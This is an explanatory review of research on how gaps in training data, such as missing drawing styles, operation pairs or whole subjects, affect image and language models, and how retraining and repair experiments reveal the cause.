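Using a synthetic voice instead of a human one may not matter much for clear readings of simple problems. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), three people recorded 100 GSM8K problems. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview solved 95% with a synthetic voice and an average of 95.67% with the human voices. Qwen2-Audio-7B solved 47% with the synthetic voice and 49% with the human ones. With only 100 problems, a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The test also didn't cover less careful speech, such as a pupil reading Marissa's problem aloud in a noisy classroom, stumbling over "12-mile" and starting again.

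## Retraining image models with and without a visual style

Researchers could test whether a lack of handwriting in training makes a model fail on Marissa's handwritten problem by training the model twice from scratch, once with handwriting and once without, and giving both copies the same pages. If only the copy without handwriting failed, they could rule out small letters, a faulty scorer and an overly hard problem as the cause, because those would affect both copies.

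Most of the training experiments described so far trained a finished model on additional examples, which leaves the cause of the original failure uncertain. Retraining is the strongest test available because it changes the suspected cause, the pretraining data. However, one run of a fairly small image model on web data takes several days on four or eight powerful processors. Much of the work has been on a single model, CLIP.

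OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained on 400 million web images with captions. Training used a contrastive loss, which moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It was far more accurate than earlier models on sketches, paintings and objects seen from odd angles. One possible reason is that the web is full of sketches and paintings, so they were not unusual inputs for CLIP.

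### Effective robustness

Researchers usually measure this ability with ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs, and with other test sets that show the same categories in a different way. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions. Comparing raw accuracy on sketches can mislead, because models that do better on ImageNet photographs tend to do better on sketches too. Effective robustness corrects for this:

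ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet's test photographs, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the other test set. The function β, derived from the results of many models trained only on ImageNet, gives the acc₂ expected of such a model for a given acc₁.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained a version of CLIP that scored 68.34% on ImageNet photographs and 44.78% on sketches (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*). A model trained on ImageNet with the same score on photographs would get roughly 14% on sketches. The difference between the two sketch scores, called effective robustness, is about 31 points.

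Effective robustness can also become positive when a model gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ImageNet models with 70% accuracy on photographs get 15% on sketches, and those with 35% get 3%. If a model in the first group starts guessing at random half the time, its scores fall to about 35% and 7.5%. Its effective robustness has risen from 0 to 4.5 points, though it has learned nothing about sketches. Comparisons are safest between models with similar accuracy on photographs.

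### The captions or the images?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

To isolate the effect of captions, researchers found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. They trained one model on these images with the captions and another with ordinary category labels. The caption model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs and the label model 48.7%, but both fell on roughly the same line when this accuracy was plotted against accuracy on the shifted test sets. Captions therefore added no effective robustness, and neither model came close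 to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

Because half a million captions might be too few to show a benefit, Fang and colleagues repeated the training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping a more varied set of images and removing most of the language. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned Flickr images scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. They trained another model on the same images without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of those images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. Captions still supplied its labels, but no language model had processed them.

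The other proposed causes also failed to explain the robustness. Earlier research had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which rules out dataset size. Changing the prompts increased effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as in the guessing example. Models trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause.

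This early work separated the effects of data from those of modality. It first kept the images fixed and changed the text, then reduced the text while keeping the images varied. Modality here refers to the training signal, since all the test inputs were images.

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, reached a similar conclusion at higher accuracy. On a test with 100 categories, an ordinary classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million. So neither captions nor hundreds of millions of images seem necessary for that level of robustness.

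"The training distribution" is still a broad answer. CLIP may have learned the general shape of objects from varied photographs, or it may have seen many sketches during training. Fang and colleagues did not vary the number of sketches, so their experiments can't distinguish these two explanations.

### Removing near-duplicates of the test images

CLIP's accuracy on the test sketches could come largely from memory if its training data contained copies of them. OpenAI did not publish that data, so the 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the duplicated sketches and 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

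That difference is only a correlation, since sketches of common objects may be both easier and more often copied. To test the cause, they used embeddings to measure how similar each test sketch was to its nearest ImageNet training image. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that ImageNet image was. For example, if a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest ImageNet photograph, a web sketch of the same dog with a similarity of 0.9 is deleted. A sketch of a bridge with a similarity of 0.4 stays unless it is too close to some other test picture.

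This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest recognised 44.78% of the sketches, down from 50.21%. Its effective robustness, calculated in the worked example, was still about 31 points. A model trained without the 12.4 million images close to any of six test sets recognised 44.12% of the sketches.

Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success with sketches. The paper attributes the rest to the scale and diversity of the data, but notes that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training set.

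### Removing the drawings altogether

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to remove a whole visual style from the training data. To sort about 200 million web images, they labelled 19,000 by hand and trained classifiers on 13,000 of these. They labelled an image a photograph if it had fine, realistic texture, and a rendition ("drawing" for short) if its texture was flat or simplified, as in a sketch, painting or piece of clip art. A third label covered collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases.

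The researchers used a fine-tuned CLIP model to select the photographs and the density-ratio method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues to select the drawings. They set strict cut-offs for both, so that 98% of the selected images in a validation sample were correct. This left about 57 million photographs and 16 million drawings, and excluded nearly two thirds of the collection as too uncertain. In a separate test sample, 95% of the images selected as photographs were photographs, so the photograph set probably contains a few drawings. If so, the experiment slightly underestimates the effect of removing drawings.

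The test sets needed cleaning too. In a sample of 1,000 pictures from one set of supposed paintings, 101 were photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. In the mixed sets, drawings replaced photographs, so the total did not change. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned test sets:

| Training images | Photographs | Drawings |
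|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced with drawings | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced with drawings | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of the web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Adding 16 million drawings raised accuracy on drawings by 24 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by about 1 point. The model trained only on photographs was much closer to ImageNet models in effective robustness on drawings. Both models had the same design, number of training images and test pictures, so neither the difficulty of the drawings nor their lack of detail can explain the gap.

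Adding drawings may have added useful subjects or words as well as a style. Drawings on the web probably show different objects from photographs and have different captions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the objects in the two sets. The nearly unchanged accuracy on photographs suggests that the new subjects and words explain only a small part of the gain, since knowledge of new objects should have improved that accuracy too.

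### Why the two results fit together

In the first experiment, removing images close to the test sketches lowered the score by about 5 points. In the second, a model trained without drawings scored 24 points lower than one trained with 16 million of them. The effects differ because the first experiment left many drawings in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the 2023 training set that had been pruned for all six tests and found that at least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million images, still consisted of drawings, compared with at least 16 million before pruning.

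The 2023 model could therefore still learn what drawings look like from millions of examples. It could learn what a dog looks like from photographs, and perhaps combine the two to recognise a drawing of a dog. The 2024 model trained only on photographs had no drawings to learn from, except any that the classifier had missed.

A search for near-duplicates thus tests for something different from a search for a shared style. The absence of Marissa's exact handwritten page from a training set shows only that the model did not memorise that page. The set may still contain a million other handwritten pages, and the coverage explanation is correct only if those are absent too.

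### How much carried over from photographs

The model scored only 17.81% on drawings, but guessing would give 0.5% or less because each test set had at least 200 categories. Training on photographs alone therefore taught the model something that carried over to drawings.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added drawings to training sets containing different numbers of photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Still, a small number of drawings improved that accuracy more than a much larger number of photographs did.

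An estimated 7.9% to 13.9% of the random sample of web images was drawings, or roughly 4.5 to 7.9 million images. The model trained on this sample scored 39.58%, only 2.5 points below the one trained on the set with 16 million drawings. Collages and other mixed pictures in the sample may have helped, so a set without them might need more drawings to do as well.

They also looked for the mixture with the best combined accuracy on photographs and drawings, but the paper gives two conflicting ranges. The main text recommends from one drawing for every three photographs to equal numbers, while a figure caption gives from equal numbers to three drawings for every photograph. The ranges overlap only at equal numbers. The test gave the two styles equal weight, so the result doesn't show which mixture is best for a model that will mostly receive photographs.

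With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most sets of drawings as models trained on ordinary web images. More photographs alone therefore seem unlikely to close the gap. All of these models used one small design, so the study did not test whether a larger model would close it. The study also compared only one pair of broad styles, and CLIP chooses among labels without writing any reasoning. The results don't show how large the effect would be for handwritten arithmetic in a current language model.

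### Other styles and new combinations

A model that lacks one style has usually seen many others. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested how much those help. They trained small CLIP models on photographs and chosen combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles, with training sets of similar size. All the models had to recognise the same sketches:

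| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of different objects that were also answer options | 28.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of objects that were not answer options | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches that included the tested objects | 44.3% |

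This confirms that training on a style matters, but it narrows the earlier finding. Training on other styles, without any sketches from the collection being tested, closed about 40% of the gap between the first and last rows. Adding sketches of unrelated objects closed about 70%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same kind of combination explains why accuracy held up when the 2023 study removed near-duplicates.

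The third row is surprising because adding sketches slightly lowered accuracy. If a model is trained on sketches of cats but not dogs, it may learn to associate sketches with cats and then label a sketched dog as a cat. Sketches of objects that aren't among the model's possible answers can't cause this mistake. But those sketches came from a different collection, so the choice of objects wasn't the only difference in the comparison.

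Similarly, a model that has seen handwriting mostly in transcription exercises, like those in FineVision, might transcribe a handwritten question instead of answering it, though these experiments did not test that.

Transfer almost disappeared with doodles. A model that had seen doodles of some objects recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those objects, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. To test whether captions that named the style had led the model to treat doodles separately, Kempf and colleagues removed the style from all the captions, but accuracy on the other objects fell to 0.7%. Doodles shared fewer of the model's important neurons with other styles, which fits the idea that the model had learned to recognise them through a separate mechanism. It remains unclear whether that caused the failure.

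Captions may still help somewhat, even if the choice of images matters more. In experiments by Kempf and colleagues, ordinary classifiers became more robust when trained on more styles, but CLIP consistently outperformed them. The researchers think richer captions may be responsible.

New combinations of objects seem easier for image models than new combinations of object and style. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures whose objects had all appeared in the training data, but never all together. CLIP was about as good at finding the picture that matched a caption for these combinations as for familiar ones.

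The geometric mean of how often each object had occurred predicted the model's success. For two objects, this is the square root of the product of their counts. If one occurs a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The rare object lowers the prediction sharply, as it should if the model has to recognise both. The study did not cover styles, and it compared finished models without retraining any, so the link with frequency is correlational.

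In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data and the range of combinations separately in controlled experiments. A wider range of combinations improved performance on new ones, while more data alone did not have the same effect. CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but was far from perfect.

### When an unfamiliar picture is not a problem

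Many older robustness tests added blur, noise or compression to ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that all three are common in web images. A web-trained model may therefore score well on these tests only because it saw the same distortions in training.

The researchers designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. One large CLIP-based model recognised 99.8% of the original photographs, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. After fine-tuning on the distortions, it recognised 80.6% of the mosaics and 67.4% of the pictures with stickers, so many of the pictures it had missed still contained enough information to be recognised.

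The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the distortions. People did better on the strongest version of a distortion that cuts the picture into bent vertical lines. Distortions that are new to a model can lower its accuracy without making it less accurate than a person, and part of the drop occurs because the distortions hide the object.

The evidence that the distortions were new to the models is reasonable but incomplete. Li and colleagues showed that the pictures' embeddings were farther from those of web images than the older test pictures' embeddings were. They also cited the models' lower accuracy as a sign of unfamiliarity, which makes that part of the argument circular.

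### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Because retraining is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to estimate its result. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides test pictures into those that pretraining probably covered and those it probably did not, based on how closely a pretrained model matches each picture to its label. This is quick, but a poor match can have other causes. Most of the worst-matching pictures had the wrong label.

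Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make a finished CLIP model forget. They trained its image encoder until a classifier had trouble telling pictures from DomainNet, a collection of photographs and several kinds of drawing, from random noise. At the same time, they trained CLIP on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. A control model had only the ordinary training. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

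| Test pictures | Original CLIP | Ordinary training only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet doodles | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |

Accuracy fell by 12 points on DomainNet's sketches, but it also fell on DomainNet's photographs. The model did almost as well as before on the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. If the procedure had erased sketching as a style, accuracy should have fallen sharply on both sets of sketches. It seems to have damaged the model's accuracy on DomainNet's pictures in particular, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had never been trained on sketches.

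## Training language models on data with known gaps

Outsiders rarely know exactly what data a leading language model was trained on, so they usually can't confirm a suspected gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model themselves and choosing what to leave out. Some have left out a pair of operations, others a setting for word problems, and others a whole subject such as medicine. They then measured what the model couldn't do and, in most cases, how much of the missing data it needed to catch up.

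### Letter puzzles with a missing pair

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch only on DataAlchemy, a set of letter puzzles they created. The puzzles use two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (rot-13), and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction to apply F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate step, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN.

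Two operations make four ordered pairs. In the main test, a model was trained on three of these pairs and then given the fourth, so its training data included both operations but not that pair. It got both the steps and the answer right on 100% of puzzles with a pair from training and on 0.01% of puzzles with the new pair. Accuracy was 0% when the pair included an operation that was absent from the training data.

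On the new pair, the model always got the intermediate step right and then applied the wrong second operation. For example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

The choice of training pairs helps to explain this. If a model is trained on F1-F1, F1-F2 and F2-F1, every training puzzle that starts with F2 continues with F1. The model can get all of those puzzles right by always applying F1 after F2, so it doesn't need to learn to follow the second instruction in them.

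Correct answers could also be misleading. A model trained on F1-F2 got every answer right on F2-F1 but none of the written steps. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model had reached the right answers by applying them in the order it knew. Zhao and colleagues also paired F2 with a third operation, which reverses the letters. Order affects the result for that pair, and accuracy on the swapped order was 0%.

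The researchers also varied the length of the puzzles. A model trained only on four-letter strings solved none with two, three, five or six letters, and often added or dropped letters to return to the familiar length. A three-letter string is no harder than a four-letter one, so difficulty can't explain these failures. Arranging the training text to vary in length improved the results.

Finally, they inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the puzzles. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens, and insertions lowered it most. The inserted token was new to the model, so its vector was presumably untrained, as with "SolidGoldMagikarp". Not all the altered puzzles are equivalent to the originals, because deleting a letter or an instruction changes the problem.

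The model quickly learned the missing pair when the new puzzles made up about 0.015% of the data. That is about 69 puzzles if the percentage refers to the 456,976 possible four-letter strings.

### A bound that hardly notices the repair

Zhao and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B √[log(1/δ) / 2n]

R̂_train is the model's average loss on n training examples, R_test is its expected loss on test inputs, B is the largest possible loss, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

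Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, so B is 1. Suppose also that the model makes no errors in training and n is large enough to ignore the last term. If Δ is 0.1, the error rate on the test is at most 20%. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the bound is 100% or more, so it no longer limits the error rate.

In the letter puzzles, the missing pair never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound is 200%. Adding the pair as 0.015% of the training mixture lowers Δ only to 0.99985 and the bound to 199.97%, yet the model goes from almost complete failure to learning the pair.

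The factor of 2 is also unnecessary, because for a loss between 0 and B, the difference in expected loss is at most BΔ. Removing it would make the bound useful for some distances above one half, but not here, where the bound would still be 99.985%. The last term assumes that the model was chosen independently of the training examples, whereas training fits the model to them.

In a second theorem, Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls exponentially as a puzzle includes more new elements. They effectively assume this result by having each new element multiply the chance of success by a fixed factor.

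### Small models, toy tasks and larger models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent modern reasoning models. He also argues that applying fixed operations to letters is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has gone wrong. He adds that people also reason badly outside the fields they know.

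The size objection has a partial answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on the puzzles:

| Test after fine-tuning on two-step puzzles | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Pair that includes a new operation | 0% | 0% |
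| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |
| Familiar pair with 5% noise | 32.30% | 9.96% |

These results are weak evidence about gaps in pretraining, because the gap was in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples. That much training on so few kinds of puzzle could have taught the models a fixed routine, even if they could have handled new pairs before fine-tuning. The labels F1 and F2 also had no meaning outside the puzzles, so the models could learn what they meant only from the fine-tuning data. A better test of what the models learned in pretraining would explain the operations in plain English.

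In The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the reporter gave GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro a leap-year question that Zhao and colleagues had used as an example of illogical reasoning, and both models solved it. A single question is weak evidence, but the result shows that not all large models make the original error.

For the coverage explanation, how narrow the training data was matters more than whether the puzzles count as reasoning. DataAlchemy is good evidence that a model trained on three combinations can learn three routines, but it doesn't show what a model learns from web text, which contains vastly more combinations.

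### When models succeed on what they haven't seen

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a model with 59.5 million parameters on much more varied data. They generated random, meaningless programs in MicroPy, a small programming language they invented, and the model learned to carry out these programs one step at a time. It then ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic problems, and predicted every token correctly within the lengths tested. Some of these programs took 7,552 lines of working, about 60 times as many as the longest in training.

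Almost none of the test programs resembled the training programs as a whole, but each was a long series of familiar steps. The steps were familiar because MicroPy has a small, fixed set of rules, and the researchers made sure that the training data covered all of them in many different contexts. They also erased finished working so that the input didn't grow with every step. The letter models had also practised each operation, but in so few contexts that they could learn the pair instead of the rule.

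Longer training can also matter. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) describes models trained on the effects of moves in small artificial worlds, with some moves left out of the training data. It reports that when models had to predict the result of two moves at once, they worked out the missing moves from rules such as "this move undoes that one" with at least 93% accuracy. In one such world, they had learned all the training moves after 1,200 steps but needed about 16,000 to get half of the missing ones right. An investigator who stopped at 1,200 steps would have blamed the gap in the data. However, the models never learned rules in which repeating a move three, four or five times leads back to the start.

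Training on written reasoning can also help. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on intermediate steps learned to handle new combinations, which similar models had struggled with in earlier studies.

Some large models handle very odd text well. In 2023, Cao and colleagues scrambled the letters inside every word of a sentence, and GPT-4 restored the sentences almost perfectly. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues split ordinary text into unusual tokens, down to single characters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters kept most of its accuracy. Neither study shows that such text was absent from the training data, because misspellings and spelled-out words are common online. But such inputs are surely much rarer than ordinary text, so rarity alone doesn't predict failure.

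One reason may be that models learn general methods. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, these documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions they usually didn't, but many showed a method, such as a formula or a piece of code. A search of the training data for problems like Marissa's could therefore find nothing, even though the model had learned from that data how to solve them.

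Language models can also learn from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 could use some basic French even though it was trained on English documents with occasional French phrases.

### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

The letter models learned by imitating worked solutions, which may have tied them to familiar pairs. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that models trained by imitation tend to overfit the combinations they see most often, while models rewarded for correct final outputs did better on new combinations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning worked best when the model had first learned the basic skills separately.

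Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much pretraining it takes for reinforcement learning to carry a skill into a new setting. The experiment had five steps:

1. A program generated arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others. The number of operations, from 2 to 20, set the difficulty.
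2. The program worded each problem as a story about either zoo animals or schools. The same calculation could appear in either setting.
3. The researchers pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The zoo problems covered every difficulty. The school problems had only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data.
4. Every model then had the same reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems, half about zoos and half about schools, at every difficulty.
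5. Each model made 128 attempts at each school test problem. It passed if at least one attempt had every step and the answer right.

Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to school problems when these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. It succeeded when they made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. The models had learned long calculations only from zoo problems, so they must have combined that skill with what they had learned from the simple school problems.

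Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that earn a reward, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never solves a school problem. Rewards stayed flat throughout training for the models that had too little exposure to such problems. Training on worked solutions might have succeeded, because they supply correct answers that the model would otherwise have to find itself. The model that saw no school problems in pretraining may also have lacked useful vectors for some school words, in which case its result would partly reflect unfamiliar vocabulary.

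The 1% figure is not a general threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and the content of the examples also mattered. In another experiment, models whose pretraining data contained 0.1% school problems, covering every difficulty, improved on school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When pretraining contained 1% simple school problems, reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone transferred very little. Making 10% of the reinforcement learning problems about schools raised the pass rate by more than 76 points.

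The same percentage is also more text in a larger dataset. In this experiment, 0.1% of the data was about 10 million tokens. In Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data, 0.1% would be about 5.9 billion. A kind of problem could therefore make up far less than 0.1% of a large model's data and still appear more often than the school problems did in this experiment.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

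Rathi and Radford removed medical content from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They tried two methods. Document filtering removed whole pages about medicine. Token filtering kept the pages but did not train the models to predict individual medical words and phrases, and one version also hid those words and phrases from the models.

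With either method, the largest model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. The model with hidden tokens predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the ratio was about 1/30, probably because medical phrases remained in pages about other things.

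The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text, and the gap between them and the unfiltered models narrowed as size increased. But probes of their internal features did not reliably separate neurology from infectious disease. A model may therefore detect that an input is unfamiliar but lack the features needed to distinguish it from other unfamiliar inputs.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Marosi and Antal (2026) report in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that this took less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining, and that the share fell as the models grew. This figure is only for predicting medical text, which may recover sooner than the ability to answer exam questions.

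Models don't always regain missing knowledge quickly. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to dangerous weapons from the pretraining data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. According to Marosi and Antal, the model resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, equal to 0.055% of its pretraining. That may have been too little data to fill the gap.

Marosi and Antal also trained a model of 7 billion parameters with 97% of the usual text on Rust, a programming language, filtered out. Its accuracy in predicting Rust terms was 52%, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at predicting other text. When the Rust text returned, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Writing code that worked took longer to recover:

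| Share of Rust code that compiled | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| When the Rust text returned | 18% | 45% |
| After further training equal to 13% of the original | 37% | 41% |

They repeated the experiment with 12 smaller models trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of these models closed half of the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% as much of the missing subject's text as a model starting from scratch needs.

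Their chess experiments show where such savings can come from. They trained models only on games in which no king was ever in check, then showed them positions with a check. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the move actually played highest in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as models trained on all games (68% to 71%), because ordinary positions had taught them a lot about good moves. A related model had seen checks but never trained on the replies. It had learned which moves are good but not that a player must respond to a check, and it gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check.

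### How to read a repair

If further training on a few examples fixes a failure, those examples probably didn't teach the whole skill. The model likely had the ability already but was unfamiliar with the form of the input. A failure that takes a lot of data to fix is more likely due to missing knowledge or a missing skill. The letter puzzles fit the first case, since the model could already carry out both operations. Qwen3-VL-8B fits it too, since it recovered quickly on images of arithmetic problems after training on its own typed solutions.

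A few thousand examples may be very little for handwriting but plenty for a list of capital cities, so the number of examples a repair takes means little without a comparison. Marosi and Antal compared each repair with the amount of data that a new model of the same size needed to reach the same level. Teaching the most advanced checkpoints the missing replies to check took 0.10% to 0.78% of that amount, or 3.1% to 7.5% including the short run that restarted training.

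Repairing a gap with little data doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a well-trained model may learn anything new quickly. To test this, Marosi and Antal created a false rule by swapping the labels of the chess moves. A new model learned the true and false rules about equally fast. The trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the false rule as for the true one, so they had already learned something specific to the true rule.

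The same control could work for handwriting. An investigator could train one copy of a model to transcribe handwritten digits correctly and another to swap them consistently, for example writing 4 for every 7. If the first copy learned much faster, the model could probably already read some handwriting. If both learned equally fast, the repair would point more to quick learning than to an existing ability.

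Models that have lost a skill also respond to further training differently from models that never had it. Marosi and Antal took some models that could reply to check and trained them to reply wrongly. When ordinary training resumed, still without practice on checks, these models regained much of the skill within 12 steps, while models that had never learned it barely changed. When all the missing data was restored, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those that had lost it. If training on unrelated material repairs a failure, the model probably already had the ability, but it was suppressed.

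The repair also has to work on new examples of the same gap. Marosi and Antal trained one chess model on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block. The probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of that kind, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. The training taught the model one kind of reply and not the general rule. Similarly, a model that learns to solve Marissa's problem in one pupil's handwriting should also solve a different problem in another pupil's handwriting.

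A failed repair is harder to interpret because the training method may be at fault, as it may have been with the school problems. Facts are a special case because training on a few dozen birthdays can teach a model how to answer questions about birthdays, but it can't teach the model anyone else's birthday. If accuracy rises only for the people in the training examples, the model hadn't learned the other birthdays. If it rises for other people too, the model had probably already learned their birthdays and had trouble with the form of the question.
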